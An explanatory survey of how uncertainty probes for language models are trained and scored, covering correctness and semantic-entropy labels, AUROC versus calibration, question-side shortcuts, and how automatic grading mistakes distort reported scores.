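# Choosing the ground truth for uncertainty probes in language models

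## What an uncertainty probe is and what it can be checked against

An uncertainty probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and predicts how uncertain the model is about its answer. Language models write false answers as fluently as true ones, but a dependable uncertainty score would let a system decline to answer, or pass the question to a person, when the score is high. One way to get a score is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and measure how much the answers vary. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) estimates that this takes five to ten times as much computation as a single answer. A probe adds almost no computation beyond that needed to generate the answer.

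Building a probe takes labelled examples, but no one has a collection of questions labelled with how uncertain a language model really was. Researchers train and test probes against substitutes, such as whether the answer was right, and these often give conflicting labels.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software then picks one at random, weighted by these probabilities. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, use the question "Who directed Fight Club?" as an example. The software might pick "David", append it to the question and run the model again on the longer sequence, and then it might pick "Fincher". It produces an answer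 of any length this way, one token per run.

Under greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same question gets the same answer each time. Under sampling, it draws each token at random, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours more probable tokens. Sampling ten answers to one question can give ten different answers.

A language model first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds an update that can include information from earlier tokens. The vector at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, has 28 layers, 2,048 numbers in each hidden state, and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. A twenty-token question therefore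 produces 560 hidden states before the model generates its first token. The model turns only one of them, the last layer's state at the last position, into probabilities for the next token.

### Fitting a probe

Kossen and colleagues follow the usual recipe. They put questions from standard question-answering datasets to a model, let it write one greedy answer to each, and saved the hidden state at a chosen layer and token position. To each saved vector *h* they attached a label, 0 or 1. Then they fitted a logistic regression, which computes

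p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*, *b* is a constant, and *p* is the predicted probability that the label is 1. Fitting means adjusting *w* and *b* until *p* comes out high for the examples labelled 1 and low for the others. With hidden states of 2,048 numbers there are 2,049 values to adjust, and the language model itself stays unchanged. The last step is to run the probe on held-out questions, which played no part in the fitting.

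This is a linear probe. Its output is just a weighted sum of the hidden state, so it can succeed only where the label varies along a single direction in the space of hidden states. But in *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that small neural networks did little better than linear probes when the input was rich, such as a raw hidden state. The probes also needed few examples, improving only modestly beyond 128 to 256 labelled answers.

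The token position a probe reads limits what it can detect. Kossen and colleagues tried the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, and the last token of the finished answer. Reading at the end of the question takes less compute, and their probes predicted semantic entropy only slightly worse from there. But the hidden state at that point is the same however the answer turns out. Suppose a model samples its answers and gets a question right six times in ten. The same hidden state then precedes six right answers and four wrong ones, so no probe on that state can separate them. The position is also easy to get wrong. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, disclose that an early version of their code kept recording after the model had begun to answer, so output tokens leaked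 into states that should have covered only the question.

### Training label and scoring label

The researcher uses a label to train the probe, to choose settings such as the layer or a cut-off, and to score the finished probe. The label need not be the same at each step.

Some work uses correctness as the label throughout. *LUMOS* (2026), for example, trains a separate logistic regression at every layer to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, keeps the layer that does this best on a development set, and applies that layer's probe to the test questions.

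Kossen and colleagues trained their main probe to predict whether semantic entropy, a measure of how widely sampled answers spread over distinct meanings, was high or low. They scored it against both semantic entropy and correctness, and the claim that it detects hallucinations rests on the correctness score. For comparison, they trained another probe directly on correctness. In the summary comparisons, they chose each probe's layers by its performance on the kind of data it was trained on. For Llama-3-70B, this gave layers 76 to 80 for the semantic-entropy probe and layers 31 to 35 for the correctness probe. The two probes in that comparison therefore differ in the layers they read as well as in their training label, so a gap between their scores may not come from the label alone.

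Other researchers who borrow the method make the same switch. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a semantic-entropy probe among its baselines and scores it on how well it picks out wrong answers. The model that assigns the labels can also change while the label is still called "correctness". Srey and colleagues used one language model to mark answers when they trained correctness probes on benchmark questions. When they tested those probes on long free-form text, they used a different one because it agreed better with human judgements there.

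Scoring a probe against correctness is the right test when the goal is to catch wrong answers, whatever the probe was trained on. A good score is evidence that the probe predicts errors, but concluding that it measures the model's uncertainty requires a further argument.

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of the training label is to change only the label. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) comes close to this. It fits the same logistic regression to hidden states from the same position, using correctness, semantic entropy or a self-assessment score as the label.

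### Why there is no direct measurement

Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, define uncertainty as the spread of a model's predictive state and state that it has no ground truth. A person can check whether a photograph shows a cat, but if a model reports 80% confidence in one answer, checking whether that answer is right does not show whether 80% was the true figure. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this the "judge problem", meaning that no one can decide how uncertain the model should have been.

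Keeling and Street find it plausible that language models have degrees of confidence, but consider the evidence inconclusive. Even if models have them, the standard measurements may miss them. The share of repeated samples that agree depends on the temperature, which the user sets, whereas a model's confidence would presumably be encoded in its weights. They argue that sampling at temperature 1 from the full distribution removes this distortion, but there is still no account of why the spread of answers should track confidence.

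Simulation can establish what probability a model should report, but not how uncertain the model itself is. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) built artificial worlds in which the probability of each outcome is known exactly. One invented credit memo, for instance, implies a 12.3% chance that the company defaults, so a model given the memo should report 12.3%. If it reports 50%, the benchmark shows that the report is wrong, but not whether the model was undecided between the outcomes or had settled on one and expressed it poorly.

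That leaves the stand-ins, of which four are in common use:

- Correctness is whether the model's answer matches a reference answer.
- Sampling agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the most common answer.
- Semantic entropy is the spread of the samples over distinct meanings, and it is zero when all of them mean the same.
- Verbalized confidence is the figure or phrase the model produces when asked how sure it is.

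All four also serve as training labels. *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (2025), for example, trains a probe on verbalized confidence to avoid the need for human labeling. Correctness is the most common standard for evaluation, used in 146 of the 159 papers that Liang and colleagues counted.

### Four questions, four labels

The table below shows invented results for one model answering four questions, with ten samples per question. Semantic entropy is in natural-log units, so its maximum here is 2.30, reached when all ten samples have different meanings.

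| Question (invented) | Ten sampled answers | Main answer | Sampling agreement | Semantic entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain: "How much of their brain do people use?" | "10%" ten times | Wrong | 1.0 | 0 | 95% |
| Birthplace: "Where was this minor engraver born?" | Ten different towns | Wrong | 0.1 | 2.30 | 90% |
| Joker: "Who played the Joker?" | Ledger 4, Nicholson 3, Phoenix 3 | Right | 0.4 | 1.09 | 80% |
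| Potassium: "What is the symbol for potassium?" | "K" ten times | Right | 1.0 | 0 | 60% |

Which questions this model seems uncertain about depends on the kind of label. Correctness singles out the brain and birthplace questions, and it is the only label by which the brain question stands out. Sampling agreement and semantic entropy both single out birthplace and Joker, although every Joker answer is right. Stated confidence is lowest for potassium, the only question the model answers both correctly and consistently.

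Real methods diverge about as much. Chen and colleagues compared two methods on a science dataset. One was semantic entropy, and the other used the probability the model puts on "True" when asked about its own answer. They took the tenth of questions that each method rated most uncertain. Only 8% of the questions on either list were on both.

### Ranking well and giving accurate probabilities

Most papers summarise a probe's performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

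Suppose a probe assigns the questions in the table uncertainty scores of 0.2 (brain), 0.9 (birthplace), 0.7 (Joker) and 0.1 (potassium). The AUROC of these scores depends on the label they are checked against. If the label is high semantic entropy, the positive cases are birthplace and Joker. Both score higher than brain and potassium, so all four pairs are in the right order and AUROC is 1.0. If the label is a wrong answer, the positive cases are brain and birthplace. Brain scores lower than Joker, so only three of the four pairs are in the right order and AUROC is 0.75. If the label is stated confidence below 75%, potassium is the only positive case. It has the lowest score, so AUROC is 0. Four questions are far too few for a real test, but AUROC is calculated the same way with four thousand.

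The brain question resembles those in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy from five samples separated right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA with an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes on hidden states. The dataset is designed to elicit confident errors, so the gap is probably wider than on ordinary questions.

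AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot show whether answers that a probe rates 80% likely to be right are right 80% of the time. That property is calibration, commonly measured by expected calibration error (ECE). Computing ECE means sorting the predictions into bins, often ten of equal width, finding the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the share of answers that were right, and averaging the gaps, weighted by bin size. For example, a probe might give ten answers a 90% chance of being right, of which seven are right, and ten more a 60% chance, of which six are right. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.10.

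A probe can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Thirteen of those twenty answers were right, so a probe that output 65% for every answer would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and it would be no help in finding the wrong answers. Halving all of the original probe's predictions raises its ECE from 0.10 to 0.275 but leaves its AUROC unchanged, because the answers stay in the same order.

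Verbalized confidence can come close to the constant forecaster in practice. On 842 questions with about 28% answered correctly, Ghosh and colleagues found that it scored better on ECE (0.037) than sampling agreement did (0.070). It did so by staying near the overall success rate. Sampling agreement was about twice as good on resolution, which measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. ECE also changed with the number of bins. On identical predictions, their hidden-state probe scored 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten.

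Liang and colleagues found 146 papers that evaluate against correctness, and 81 of them report only ranking measures. Their results can help decide which answers to check first, but they don't show whether answers that a probe rates 80% likely to be correct are right 80% of the time.

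## Correctness as the label

Correctness can mean at least three different quantities, and the same question can count as a success under one and a failure under another.

### Three versions of correctness

The simplest version grades one main answer per question. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) put questions to six models at temperature 0 and recorded 1 if the answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions, and those replies received the same 0 as false answers.

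Another version of the label is the success rate, the share of many sampled answers that are right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sampled 30 answers per question at temperature 1. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training set. The prediction *p* that minimises the training loss, −(20 ln *p* + 10 ln(1 − *p*)), is 2/3, so training on these yes-or-no labels teaches the model to predict the success rate.

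The remaining version is whether the model can answer the question at all. This depends on the question rather than on any one answer, so it is natural to probe the hidden state before the answer begins. There is no agreed test for it. Kadavath and colleagues usually counted a question as known if the model's success rate on it was above 0.5, but sometimes lowered the threshold to 0.25 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that their model rarely solved. *HACK* (2025) distinguishes having the knowledge from giving the right answer. Its experiments vary the prompt to induce wrong answers to questions that the model has the knowledge to answer.

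Suppose a model answers "In what year did Tower Bridge open?" ten times and gives the right year, 1894, four times. The table shows the label under each version for two invented patterns of wrong answers. Here, the main answer means the most common one.

| Version of correctness | Wrong answers: 1886 three times, 1892 three times | Wrong answers: 1886 six times |
|---|---|---|
| Main answer is right | 1 | 0 |
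| Success rate | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Can answer, cut at 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Can answer, cut at 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

In the left-hand column, the same question counts as a success, a 0.4 or a failure, depending on the label. The main-answer label also changes between the columns, although the model is right equally often, because it depends on whether the wrong answers are concentrated on one year.

Applying a threshold to the success rate to get a binary label adds noise. If the true rate is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5, ten samples will contain six or more right answers about 17% of the time, which gives the question the wrong label. With thirty samples, the chance of a wrong label is still about 10%. A high success rate can also come from luck. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]", which a model could get right about three times in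 four by picking integers at random.

None of these versions records how the wrong answers are distributed, so a question on which the model repeats one wrong answer can get the same label as one on which its wrong answers vary.

### Correctness probes since 2022

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic added an output to a 52-billion-parameter model and trained it to predict the model's success rate from the question. They updated the whole model in training, so the result was not strictly a probe, but later work trained probes for the same task. After training on the trivia set TriviaQA, the predictor reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions and was well calibrated on them. Its predictions also changed with information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the predicted chance of success rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article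 containing the answer came first.

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network on a language model's hidden states, leaving the language model unchanged. They used the truth of a statement as the label, whether or not the model had written the statement. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34", then trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for one model and 83% for another, compared with 50% for guessing. On 245 sentences written by the weaker model, the best accuracy was 64%, or 71% after they tuned the cut-off on some of those sentences. Azaria and Mitchell conceded that in practice it may be more useful to detect whether a model is sure of a statement than whether the statement is true.

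More recent work mostly returns to the model's own output and tries to predict early whether it will be correct. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues built a probe from the difference between the average hidden state before right answers and the average before wrong ones. Using only the hidden state at the end of the question, it scored between 0.73 and 0.83 on TriviaQA, depending on the model. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) extends the approach to programming, where the label is whether the model's first attempt passes the task's tests, and reports an AUROC of 0.881. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), the probe reads the hidden state 48 tokens into a model's written reasoning and predicts eventual correctness with an AUROC of 0.758 on answers the model had not yet stated.

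Probes trained on correctness may not all detect the same thing. In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) fitted a separate linear probe for each of 16 datasets at every layer of several models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probes predicted correctness with 58% to 76% accuracy at the best layer for each dataset. But the weight vectors for different datasets were nearly orthogonal, and a probe trained on one dataset often performed close to chance on another. The maths datasets were an exception, since probes trained on one also worked on the others.

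Cohen and colleagues conclude that the model holds several types of uncertainty. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found that most of the directions from their smaller datasets were nearly perpendicular, but they suggest a simpler explanation, that some of the probes had learned dataset-specific cues that correlate with correct answers. Both explanations fit near-perpendicular directions and poor transfer, so the phrase "the correctness direction" is misleading without the name of the dataset.

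### The argument for correctness

The argument for using this label has three premises:

1. People who rely on a model's answers need to know which ones are wrong.
2. A detector should be judged by how well it finds what its users need found.
3. Researchers can check whether an answer is wrong, give or take some mistakes in grading.

A detector should be judged against correctness because wrong answers can harm users. In medicine, for example, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) points out that a plausible but incorrect dosage can cause serious harm. However, a detector's benchmark score is informative for users only if the benchmark's errors resemble the ones they will meet.

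The argument applies only to scoring probes, since a probe trained on another label might catch more errors. It also doesn't show that a high-scoring probe measures uncertainty, and the main objection to using correctness as the label is about that inference.

Whether an answer is right depends on the world as well as on the model. When astronomers confirm new moons of Saturn, a model's answer to "How many known moons does Saturn have?" can go from right to wrong even though the model's hidden states stay the same. A more common problem is that a probe can predict correctness from facts about the question, without any information about what the model knows.

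Suppose a model gets 45 of 50 science questions right and 15 of 50 history questions. A probe that gives every science question the same high score and every history question the same low score has an AUROC of 0.81, even though it uses only the subject of each question. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, call this a domain shortcut and describe two others. A model can get about half of two-option questions right by guessing, so the format of a question helps predict success. Some questions also have several right answers when the answer key lists only one, so a probe can learn which kinds of question tend to be marked wrong.

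One proposed method estimates how well a predictor can do from the question alone, subtracts that from the probe's score, and treats the remainder as a measure of the model's awareness of its own knowledge. This measure is conservative because when the topic and the model's internal state carry the same information, the subtraction attributes all of it to the topic.

### How much the question alone predicts

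Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a classifier on embeddings of each question's text from a separate OpenAI model. On TriviaQA it beat the hidden-state probe for five of the six models, scoring 0.852 against 0.804 for Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison slightly favours the text classifier, because it was a fitted logistic regression and the probe was only a difference of averages. The probe did better on most of the other datasets, which suggests that it had learned a signal less specific to trivia.

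In the programming study, prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657, well below the probe's 0.881, but length is only one of many cues in a prompt. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports that surface features predicted correctness about as well as hidden states did across different questions. Some signal remained between two answers to the same question. This comparison is more informative because both answers share the question's topic, format and difficulty.

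Another way to test the objection is to train a probe on model B's hidden states to predict model A's errors. If it does as well as a probe on A's own hidden states, the signal is probably something any model could extract from the question. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), two large models fine-tuned to predict correctness had no advantage in predicting the correctness of their own answers. The stronger one predicted both models' correctness better than the weaker one did.

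*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) at first found much the same with linear probes on three models of similar size. But pairs of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so a signal about B's own knowledge would usually predict A's correctness too. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, probes on a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% on facts and none on maths.

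The 5% gap is evidence that hidden states contain something specific to their own model, but it isn't the gain to expect on an ordinary test set. On those questions B is right exactly when A is wrong, so any information about B's knowledge pushes the borrowed probe towards the wrong prediction. Kadavath and colleagues found a difference of similar size in 2022. They compared two models trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of them got right. Each model's predicted chance of success averaged five to seven percentage points higher on the questions that only it got right than on those that only the other did.

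So on factual questions there is some model-specific signal, though a probe can get most of its usual score from another model's hidden states. This may not matter to someone who only wants to catch errors. If a medical assistant is bad at dosages, a probe that flags every dosage question is useful. It stops being useful when the questions change, or when the user needs to know which of two dosage answers to trust.

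### Errors that come from a learned association

Another difficulty is that wrong answers arise in different ways. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) gives the example of a model trained on text that often pairs "Barack Obama" with "Chicago". The model may answer "Chicago" both to "Barack Obama studied in the city of", which is right, and to "Barack Obama was born in the city of", which is wrong. Both answers come from the same association, whereas a made-up birthplace for an obscure person has no such association behind it.

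Cheang and colleagues built 12,293 queries from Wikidata, a public database of facts, asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They took one greedy answer per query from LLaMA-3-8B and from Mistral-7B, and graded each one right or wrong. They then sorted the wrong answers with an intervention on attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones:

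1. They ran the query normally and recorded the probabilities for the next token.
2. They ran it again with attention to the person's name blocked.
3. They measured how far the probabilities had moved, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.
4. They called an error *associated* if the shift was larger than the average shift for right answers, and *unassociated* otherwise.

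LLaMA gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The team then tested five detectors on balanced sets of right answers and one kind of error. Three of the detectors read internal states, and the team trained these separately for each kind of error. The table gives the AUROC of each detector.

| Detector | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
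|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

On LLaMA, every detector scored between 0.86 and 0.93 on unassociated errors and between 0.48 and 0.69 on associated ones. The popularity detector uses only the number of Wikipedia page views, with no access to the model, yet it came within 0.06 of the best probe on unassociated errors. This result supports the earlier objection about question-side cues.

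Associated errors are hard to catch, perhaps because their hidden states resemble those of correct answers. In LLaMA's later layers, the last-token states for unassociated errors formed a cluster, while those for correct answers and associated errors spread out and overlapped. The overlap also limited fine-tuning. After Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to decline 1,000 queries that had produced unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new queries of that kind but only 28% of the queries behind associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined among queries it had previously answered correctly.

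They conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true, though 0.69 is well above guessing. LLaMA's output probabilities were concentrated on few tokens for associated errors, as they were for right answers. A probe that gives an associated error a low uncertainty score has missed a mistake but may have described the model's state accurately, so whether the score counts as wrong depends on what the probe is for.

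### The headline score depends on the mix of errors

Popularity changes how common each kind of error is. For the least-viewed people, 5% of LLaMA's answers were right, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most-viewed, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated errors made up about 1% of all errors for the least-viewed people and 29% for the most-viewed.

AUROC compares one right answer with one wrong answer at a time, so for a fixed probe and a fixed set of right answers the overall score is a weighted average:

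AUROC = *s* × AUROC(associated) + (1 − *s*) × AUROC(unassociated)

where *s* is the share of errors that are associated. Putting in the last-token figures for LLaMA, 0.69 and 0.93, gives 0.93 for the error mix among the least-viewed people, 0.89 for the whole dataset and 0.86 for the most-viewed. If half the errors were associated it would be 0.81. These are illustrations, since the two figures come from separately trained probes and the right answers would change with popularity too. Still, a probe's headline score can fall by several points, or rise by as many, with no change in how well it handles either kind of error. A benchmark full of obscure names will flatter a correctness probe compared with the questions people usually ask, if those are mostly about well-known subjects.

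The split uses the average shift for right answers as its threshold, but nothing in the model marks that average as the point where an association begins, and many right answers must fall below it. A lower threshold would move errors from the unassociated group to the associated one, which would change *s* and probably both AUROCs. The blocking test also partly predetermines the attention probe's result, because both concern the flow of information from the person's name. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and checked it by corrupting the hidden states at the name and at the last token instead. Those interventions also affected right answers and associated errors strongly and unassociated errors much less, so the distinction does not depend on attention alone.

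## How mistakes in grading answers change a probe's score

Labeling an answer as correct or incorrect requires deciding whether it matches the reference. For multiple-choice questions, a program can compare letters. When a model answers in its own words, the test sets are usually too large to mark by hand, so researchers use an automatic grader. They compute the probe's AUROC using the grader's marks, so grading mistakes affect the score.

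### The graders in use

Many graders count the words an answer shares with the reference. ROUGE-L, originally a measure of summary quality, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. Precision, *P*, is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall, *R*, is the same length divided by the number of words in the reference. The usual score is F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). ROUGE-1 and SQuAD F1 use the same formula but ignore word order.

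Scores such as ROUGE-L and SQuAD F1 are continuous, so the researcher picks a cut-off and counts any answer that reaches it as right. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists the cut-offs used in earlier papers. Several used 0.5 for ROUGE-L, one used 0.3 for SQuAD F1, and others tried values from 0.1 to 1.0.

Embedding graders, such as SentenceBERT, turn the answer and the reference into vectors and measure how close the vectors are. They also need a cut-off. Alignment models, such as AlignScore, are small language models trained on tasks like fact verification to score whether one text agrees with another. A judging model is a large language model that is prompted with the question, the reference and the answer, and outputs yes or no. Some studies combine graders. For example, Kossen and colleagues used both a judging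 model and word-overlap F1.

The choice of grading method matters most when the model answers in a full sentence. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "When was Pride and Prejudice written?", for which the reference answer is "1813". The model answered "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." Only one of the answer's twelve words appears in the reference, so precision is 1/12, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.15.

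| Grader | Score | Cut-off | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.15 | 0.3 or 0.5 | Wrong |
| SQuAD F1 | 0.15 | 0.3 | Wrong |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.15 | 0.1 | Right |
| ROUGE-L recall | 1.0 | 1.0 | Right |
| ROUGE-2 (shared word pairs) | 0 | Any | Wrong |

ROUGE-2 gives the answer zero because a one-word reference contains no pair of words. SentenceBERT's grade would depend heavily on the cut-off, since the similarity between a sentence and a bare year is unlikely to reach 0.9 but might reach 0.4. Santilli and colleagues tried both cut-offs. AlignScore and a judging model should both mark the answer correct.

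With a one-word reference, an answer of *k* words that contains it has an F1 of 2/(*k* + 1), so an answer longer than five words cannot reach 0.3, and one longer than three cannot reach 0.5. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* that most references in the standard question-answering sets are only one or two words long.

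Grading by word overlap also marks some wrong answers as correct. The answer "23 episodes" has an F1 of 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes". Recall ignores the length of the answer, so a model could pass by listing several years, including the right one.

*LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) still grades answers partly by word overlap. It counts an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score is at least 0.7 or if BLEURT, a trained similarity model, scores it above 0.5. When the reference is one word, only a one-word answer can pass the ROUGE-L test, so longer answers count as correct only if they pass the BLEURT test.

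### Mistakes unrelated to the probe's score

Suppose first that the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the probe's score. Among truly right answers, those the grader marks wrong have the same distribution of scores as the rest, and the same holds for truly wrong answers that the grader marks right. Santilli and colleagues derive what happens to AUROC in this case in an appendix.

Let *p* be the share of answers marked right that are right, and *n* the share of answers marked wrong that are wrong. (The appendix calls these the true positive and true negative rates, which usually mean something else.) Let *A* be the true AUROC, the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one. To compute the observed AUROC, the researcher compares answers marked right with answers marked wrong. Each pair falls into one of four cases:

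| Answer marked right is really | Answer marked wrong is really | How often | Chance the second scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | *pn* | *A* |
| Right | Right | *p*(1 − *n*) | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | (1 − *p*)*n* | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Right | (1 − *p*)(1 − *n*) | 1 − *A* |

Multiplying the last two columns, adding up the rows and simplifying gives

observed AUROC − 0.5 = (*p* + *n* − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

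With *p* = 0.9, *n* = 0.8 and a true AUROC of 0.85, the right-hand side is 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.245, so the observed AUROC is 0.745. Even a perfect probe would score only 0.85 with this grader.

As long as *p* + *n* is greater than 1, grading mistakes move every method's AUROC towards 0.5 by the same proportion and leave the ranking of methods unchanged, apart from chance variation in a finite test set. But they make differences between methods harder to detect. Two probes with true AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.80 would score 0.745 and 0.71, so the gap shrinks from 0.05 to 0.035.

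The relation also applies outside language models. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) uses an equivalent relation in a setting where the supposed positives and the supposed negatives are both mixtures of true positives and true negatives. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) defines that setting.

Both *p* and *n* depend on the grader and on how often the model is right. Suppose a grader mismarks 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If half of the model's answers are right, *p* and *n* are both 0.9, and a true AUROC of 0.85 becomes 0.78. If only a tenth are right, half of the answers marked right are wrong, and the observed AUROC drops to 0.67. A probe can therefore score lower on a harder dataset even if the probe and the grader are both as accurate as before.

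### Mistakes that share a cause with the score

The ranking of uncertainty methods can change when the same property of an answer affects both the grader's mistakes and the uncertainty score. Length is the best-documented example. Word-overlap graders tend to mark long correct answers wrong, and many uncertainty scores rise with length. For instance, the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. Each is below 1, so longer answers usually get lower probabilities and look more uncertain.

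Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of four kinds of answer: short right, long right, short wrong and long wrong. Length doesn't predict correctness here, so its true AUROC as an uncertainty score is 0.5. If the grader's only mistake is to mark every long right answer wrong, only the short right answers are still marked right. Length gives them a lower score than both groups of long answers and the same score as the short wrong ones, so its observed AUROC is (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3 ≈ 0.83.

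A perfect detector also gets 0.83, because it gives the same score to short right answers and to the long right answers that the grader marked wrong. A probe with a true AUROC of 0.85, whose scores are unrelated to length, gets 0.73. Length therefore ranks above this probe, even though length is unrelated to whether an answer is right.

The same grader will make a score look worse than it is if the score falls as answers get longer. Factors other than length can also affect both the score and the grade. Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could raise a model's uncertainty and also reduce the answer's overlap with the reference.

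### What happened when researchers changed the grader

Santilli and colleagues measured this effect by changing only the grader while keeping the answers and uncertainty scores fixed. They ran eight uncertainty methods, including probes, on four models and four question-answering datasets, and computed AUROC with seven graders. Answer length, included as a baseline, was competitive under word-overlap and embedding graders but came last under AlignScore and the judging model. The relative performance of sequence probability, perplexity (a measure of how improbable the tokens are on average) and probes also varied widely between graders.

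The models were asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", which is hard to grade by word overlap, so the effect is probably smaller for one-word answers.

Janiak and colleagues found large drops in a similar comparison. They graded answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three datasets, once with ROUGE-L at a cut-off of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The table shows AUROCs for Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, with no example answers in the prompt. Eigenscore measures how much the hidden states of several sampled answers vary, and length-normalised entropy averages the per-token improbability of sampled answers.

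| Method | AUROC with ROUGE-L | AUROC with judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |

Grading answers with a judge instead of ROUGE moves semantic entropy from fourth place to first and answer length from first to fourth. The paper reports that the scores for perplexity and Eigenscore fall by 45.9% and 30.4%, but these are percentages of the lower, judge-based score. As percentages of the ROUGE-based score, the falls are 31% and 23%. Guessing scores 0.5, so it may be more informative to compare each fall with the method's original margin over guessing. Perplexity lost about three-quarters of that margin and Eigenscore a little over half.

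Random marking mistakes cannot explain these figures. ROUGE-L marked 7.8% of the answers right, while the judge marked 39.0% right. If the judge's marks are correct, at least a third of the answers that ROUGE-L marked wrong were right, so *n* is at most 0.66. If the mistakes were random, the formula above would then limit any method's score with ROUGE-L to 0.83, but answer length scored 0.934.

In another test, Janiak and colleagues repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which made them longer without changing their factual content. On NQ-Open, the AUROC under ROUGE rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions.

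Length explains some drops less well. On Mistral, Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.89, but perplexity's was −0.42, so a bias against long answers should have lowered perplexity's AUROC. No AUROC in the main results is below 0.5, which would be expected if each score's direction had been chosen to give the higher AUROC.

The Mistral figures on NQ-Open are also an extreme case. On Llama, switching from ROUGE-L to the judge raised average AUROC across the three datasets only from 0.715 to 0.725 for perplexity and from 0.751 to 0.760 for semantic entropy. Adding five example answers to the prompt reduced many of the gaps, probably because the models then copied the short format of the references.

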